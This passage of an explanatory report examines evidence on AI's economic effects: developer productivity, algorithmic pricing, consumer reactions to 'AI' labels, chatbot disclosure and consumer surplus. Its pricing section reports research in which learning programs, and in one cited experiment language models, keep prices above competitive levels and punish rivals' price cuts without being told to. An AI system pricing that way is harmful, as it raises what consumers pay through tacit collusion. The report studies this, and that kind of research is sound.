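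Estimates of AI's effect on programmers can go out of date quickly. The effect on commits grew from 40% to 180% over three generations of tools that appeared within a few years. Newer tools can also have a smaller effect than an old estimate suggests, because agents create new work, such as checking what they have done. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomised trial from 2025 in which agentic coding tools, now out of date themselves, made experienced developers 19% less productive.

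The comparison group has also changed. In 2023, most workers without the tool under test had no generative AI. At He's company, only 36 developers still worked without AI after the release of the model Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Suppose a worker completes 10 tasks a day unaided, 15 with an older assistant and 18 with a new agent. A trial of the agent would show a gain of 80% over unaided workers, but only 20% over workers with the older assistant.

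## Evidence on consumers: prices, labels and value

Trials of AI tools mostly measure what workers and firms gain, but AI affects consumers in other ways. They may pay more or less when sellers use software to set prices, react to the word "AI" itself, and value the AI tools they use. Researchers have studied all three effects but meant different things by "AI".

### Programs that learn to charge more

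Suppose the imaginary retailer and a competitor both let software price similar coats. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested whether such programs could learn to keep prices high without being told to. The researchers simulated markets in which every firm used Q-learning, a simple kind of machine learning by trial and error.

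In the basic version, two programs each chose from 15 prices and remembered only what both had charged in the previous period. That gives 225 possible situations and 3,375 combinations of a situation and a price. For each combination, a program stores an estimate of the present and future profit. After charging a price, it updates that estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

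Here α is the speed of learning and δ is the weight given to the future. Suppose α is 0.15, δ is 0.95, the old estimate is 100, the price earns a profit of 8, and the best estimate for the next situation is also 100. The new estimate is 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (8 + 95), or 100.45, so the program becomes slightly more likely to choose that price again. The programs pick prices at random at first, but over time they increasingly pick the price with the highest estimate.

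Ordinary competition would have put prices about 47% above cost in this market, and a monopoly would have charged roughly twice that markup. After learning, the programs earned 70 to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would make over competing firms. If competing firms earned €100 and firms acting as a monopoly earned €150, the programs would earn €135 to €145.

The programs had also learned to punish price cuts. If one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. When Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory or made them give little weight to future profits, most of the extra profit disappeared. This is good evidence that the threat of punishment kept prices high, rather than the programs' failure to find better ones.

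The simulations are weaker evidence about real shops. With typical settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle down, which is about 2,300 years at one price change a day or 19 months at one a minute, although prices began to rise much earlier. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also notes that most such experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that sellers commonly use it.

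How pricing programs learn strongly affects the prices they set. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) cites research in which programs that learned only from the prices they had actually charged came close to monopoly prices. Prices were competitive when programs also estimated what other prices would have earned. The paper also shows mathematically that Q-learning firms can become stuck at high prices without communicating, and that tests for punishment can miss this.

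A later version of *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) describes experiments in which language models also reached prices above the competitive level on their own, but small changes to their instructions substantially changed the outcome. A general claim that "AI raises prices" would therefore be too broad, even for simulated markets.

### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence from a real market. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it, so the researchers inferred adoption from changes in how each station set its prices.

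Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a summary also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if its largest changes in at least two of these four measures fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software was reaching the market.

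Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits. The researchers therefore used adoption at other stations of the same brand to predict whether a station would adopt, since a brand's headquarters may subsidise the software. This helps, but a headquarters that introduces new software may change its pricing policy at the same time.

Clark and Ershov report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. The increase occurred only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in markets where none did. The 2020 working paper by Assad and the same co-authors put the first increase at 9% and the second, which it measured in markets with two stations, at 28%. Both papers find the same pattern, but the size of the effect is less certain.

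A margin is only part of the price. If a station makes 8 cents on each litre, a 15% higher margin adds 1.2 cents to the price of a litre, and a 40% higher margin adds 3.2 cents.

The pattern fits the idea that the software weakened competition. If it had only helped stations predict demand, a station with no local competitors should have gained too. After every station in a market had adopted the software, each was also more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

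Whether the software was AI is much less clear. Clark and Ershov base the claim that it was on the vendors' promotional materials, which mention AI and machine learning but reveal little about how the programs work. A rule-based program that checked competitors every ten minutes and matched any price cut would also change prices more often and react faster, so the study could count its buyer as an adopter.

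### AI or automation?

Simple rules can raise prices as well. Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, collected hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large online retailers. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, early on Sundays. The daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest retailer for the same products, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

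Brown and MacKay's explanation does not depend on learning or collusion. Suppose a fast retailer's program always charges 2% less than a slow competitor. If the competitor cuts a price from €100 to €90, the fast retailer drops to €88.20 within the hour, so the cut wins few new customers. The competitor therefore has little reason to cut its price, and the fast retailer can keep its own price just below a high one.

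In their model of these five retailers, such pricing raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and lowered consumer surplus by 4%, compared with a market in which all five set prices at the same time. These figures come from a simulation, so they depend on how well the model describes the market. The price differences between retailers could also have other causes, such as customer loyalty to one shop.

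Brown and MacKay also describe an extreme case of rule-based pricing, involving two programs that did not learn. One Amazon seller's program set the price of a book at 0.9983 times a competitor's price, while the competitor's program set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round therefore raised prices by about 27%, and the book eventually cost nearly $24 million.

WTOP's *What's 'algorithmic coercion'* (January 2026) reported on newer research by MacKay, which found that one company's fast, reactive pricing algorithm could lead its competitors to raise their prices, so customers would pay more everywhere. MacKay considers real-time monitoring of competitors one of the big changes in pricing, although airlines and hotels have used pricing algorithms for years.

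This evidence is stronger for automation than for AI. In theory, fast, automatic reactions are enough to raise prices, and the German study detected adoption largely through such reactions. Learning might raise prices further, but testing that would require data on which sellers use learning programs and which use fixed rules. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities conduct a census of petrol-pricing software, which could provide such data if it recorded how each program works.

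A program that multiplies a competitor's price by a fixed number would almost certainly fall outside the EU AI Act's definition of AI, so a pricing law that used this definition would not cover the simplest way for software to raise prices. Competition law has a different gap, because it usually requires an agreement between firms. *Learning to Charge More* describes a US case in which poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then programmed their software to apply them. Programs that reach high prices without any agreement are generally lawful.

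It is also unclear how common these effects are. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how large a threat self-learning programs pose in other markets.

### Changing only the name

Some experiments keep everything about a system the same except its name. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) gave each of 397 people one of ten terms and asked what they associated with it. People considered "artificial intelligence" more human-like than most of the other terms and harder to control than a "computer program". They also thought it more capable than "machine learning", although most of today's AI is machine learning.

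The term used for a system had no detectable effect on whether participants thought it could do thirteen tasks, such as reading X-rays, better than a person. Langer and colleagues suggest that a direct comparison with humans may make people treat every term as simply "not a human".

In a second experiment, 622 people read that a system or a manager had either assigned an employee called Chris to check a machine part or rated Chris's calls with customers. People thought the evaluation of the calls was fairer and trusted it more when it came from an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it came from "artificial intelligence". For the machine part assignment, the statistical model got the lowest ratings of all.

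This experiment partly repeated a study by Min Kyung Lee, which found that people trusted an algorithm to assign work about as much as they trusted a manager. Langer and colleagues found the same with "computer program" and "robot", but significantly lower trust with "artificial intelligence" and three other terms. They conclude that the choice of word can decide whether a study replicates. The warning is fair, but wording cannot be the only reason for the different result, because one of the three other terms was "algorithm", the word Lee had used. Chance may also have played a part, since only about 44 people read each version of each story.

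Mesut Cicek and co-authors tested the term "artificial intelligence" in descriptions of eight categories of products and services. It made people less willing to buy in all eight, according to Washington State University's *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions* (2024). Fortune (2024) reports that the researchers linked this to lower emotional trust, and that people were especially reluctant to buy riskier products such as cars.

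Fortune also reports that the researchers compared "AI-powered" products with "high tech" ones, so some of the difference could come from the appeal of "high tech" rather than a dislike of AI. Participants also only said what they would buy and did not spend any money.

Later experiments give a mixed picture of what the label does:

- *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) used a pointing task. An "AI" label made people expect to perform better, but did not change how they performed or how easy they found the system to use.
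- *AI-washing* (2025) told participants both what a company said about its use of AI and what it really did. Average willingness to buy was 1.95 if the company secretly used AI while denying it, compared with 3.06 if it truthfully said it used none. Falsely claiming to use AI had no such effect.
- Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, surveyed 3,861 people. Labelling a news article as AI-generated made it seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy it described, but did not change support for the policy.
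- *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that political messages remained just as persuasive with an AI label.

These experiments measured different outcomes and often found no effect, which makes it doubtful that the word "AI" puts people off in general. None of them repeats Cicek's experiment, so they do not refute its result.

People can also react to AI when they wrongly believe it was used. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real photograph or a similar AI-generated image. Average demand for the outlet's newsletter hardly differed between the two groups, but it was about 10 percentage points lower among people who believed the image was AI-generated, even when it was real. The researchers randomly assigned the images but not the beliefs, so people who already distrusted the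 outlet may have been quicker to suspect a fake.

All these experiments estimate the effect of a word or a belief. If the imaginary retailer called its rule-based returns chatbot "AI-powered", the label might change sales even though the chatbot does not use machine learning. The retailer's demand forecast does use machine learning, but labelling it "AI-powered" cannot affect sales if customers never hear about the forecast.

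### Telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot

In *Machines versus Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) analysed an experiment in which more than 6,200 customers received a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Customers who did not know they were talking to a chatbot bought as often as those who spoke to proficient workers, and four times as often as those who spoke to inexperienced ones. Telling customers at the start that the caller was a chatbot cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7%.

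The company used the chatbot with and without the announcement, so the drop measures how customers reacted to being told they were talking to a chatbot. Customers thought the chatbot knew less and had less empathy when its identity was disclosed. The drop was smaller if the chatbot identified itself later in the conversation or if the customer had used AI before.

This is better evidence than stated intentions because customers made real purchases. But it comes from unexpected sales calls in or before 2019, when few people had held a long conversation with a machine. A customer who opens a chat window today may expect a chatbot. Since experience with AI reduced the effect, the same announcement could well matter less now, though many people also have new reasons to dislike AI.

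*Selling in the Wild* (2026) still calls the experiment by Luo and colleagues, which varied what customers knew about a single chatbot, the best-known field experiment on sales chatbots. It sets out a comparison of two language models that sell through the same interface, with the same instructions and product catalogue, so any difference in sales comes from the models. A shop deciding whether to install a sales chatbot instead needs to compare revenue per visitor with the chatbot, including any announcement, to revenue per visitor without one.

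### What people would accept to give up a tool

Many AI tools are free, so spending on them is a poor measure of their value to users. Economists can instead ask how much money people would accept to give a tool up. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month and is worth $50 to the subscriber. Giving it up saves $20, so the subscriber should accept as little as $30 a month, which equals the consumer surplus.

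Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked US users of generative AI whether they would give up "all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for one month. Each person got one randomly chosen offer between $1 and $500. As the offer rises, more people accept it, and the researchers fitted a curve to the answers:

probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × ln(offer)))

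The median value is the offer that half of users would accept. The mean is the area, up to $500, under the curve showing the share of users who would keep the tools at each offer. The yearly surplus is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by 12.

The first widely reported estimate came from a 2025 newspaper article by Collis and Brynjolfsson. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their figure of $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue from generative AI at four leading companies. The table shows how the estimate has grown. The number of users and the value per user for July 2026 are inferred from the total and from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which reports that value per user fell slightly after March.

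| Period | Mean value per user per month | Users | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $98 | 82.3 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | 98.8 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | 115.3 million | $172 billion |
| July 2026 | Slightly below $124.50 | More than 122 million | $183 billion |

The first two estimates use the same value per user, so the increase between them comes entirely from counting more users. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the higher value per user contributed more to the increase than the extra users did.

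A small group of users accounts for much of the total value. In March 2026 the median value was about $11 a month, but 12% of users refused to give up the tools for a month for $500. Those users, counted at $500 each, contribute about $60 to the mean of $124.50. If all of them would also have refused $1,000, raising the limit to that amount would add another $60 to the mean. Slides by Collis for the 2024 estimate show that about 44% of users would have given up the tools for a month for $1.

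The answers are also hypothetical, because nobody lost access or received the money. People tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, so asking what they would pay would probably produce a lower total. But the estimate is low in other respects. For example, it counts only users aged 18 to 64, and people might lose more than twelve times as much value from a year without the tools as from a month without them.

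Nearly half the users in the 2026 survey used generative AI for work. If a copywriter values a chatbot because it saves an hour a day, the same gain may appear as higher productivity in a study of firms. Adding consumer surplus to estimates of productivity gains could therefore count some benefits twice.

The $183 billion estimate is for chatbots and similar tools, and its largest omission is other kinds of AI. The question names four chatbots, so few people would think of the software that recommends films, ranks search results or filters spam. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that people may overlook even generative AI when it is part of a search engine or a customer-service chatbot. The estimate also leaves out harm, including any loss of skills and any higher prices that pricing software causes.

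Researchers could ask people how much money they would accept to go a month without a spam filter, and people could answer without knowing whether it uses AI. But their answers would measure the value of the whole filter. To find the value machine learning adds, researchers would have to compare the filter with one that uses only hand-written rules.

### Use that people do not notice

Household surveys also miss AI that people use without noticing if they follow the ITU group's advice to count only conscious use. The group gave this advice mainly because people cannot report what they haven't noticed. It acknowledged that this limits what the surveys can show, but argued that measuring conscious use still reveals how quickly people are taking up AI and which groups are being left behind.

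Counting only people who consciously use AI is sensible for questions about access and skills, but it leaves out many people whom AI affects. A driver may pay more for petrol because a learning program set the price, and a bank's fraud-detection system may block someone's card.

Conscious use can also rise when actual use doesn't. Suppose 90 of 100 people use a search engine that relies on machine learning, but only 40 know it. If the search engine adds a visible "AI" label and 20 more users realize they are using AI, the measured rate of conscious use rises from 40% to 60%, although everyone searches as before. Companies that add the label for marketing reasons could make AI seem to spread faster among consumers than it does.

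Surveys also ask about different periods. Among the questions the ITU group collected, Austria asks whether people have ever used tools that generate content, Eurostat asks about the last three months, and the UK asks about the past month. The United Nations Development Programme asks about the past twelve months. Someone who tried ChatGPT once, ten months ago, would count as a user in the Austrian and United Nations surveys but not in the other two.

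One survey in the ITU's collection asks whether people have noticed AI in a list of applications, which helps show how much of it they recognise. To measure the AI that people use without recognising it, statisticians would need information from the companies that run the services. They could ask people which search engines, shops and banks they use, and ask those companies where their software uses machine learning.
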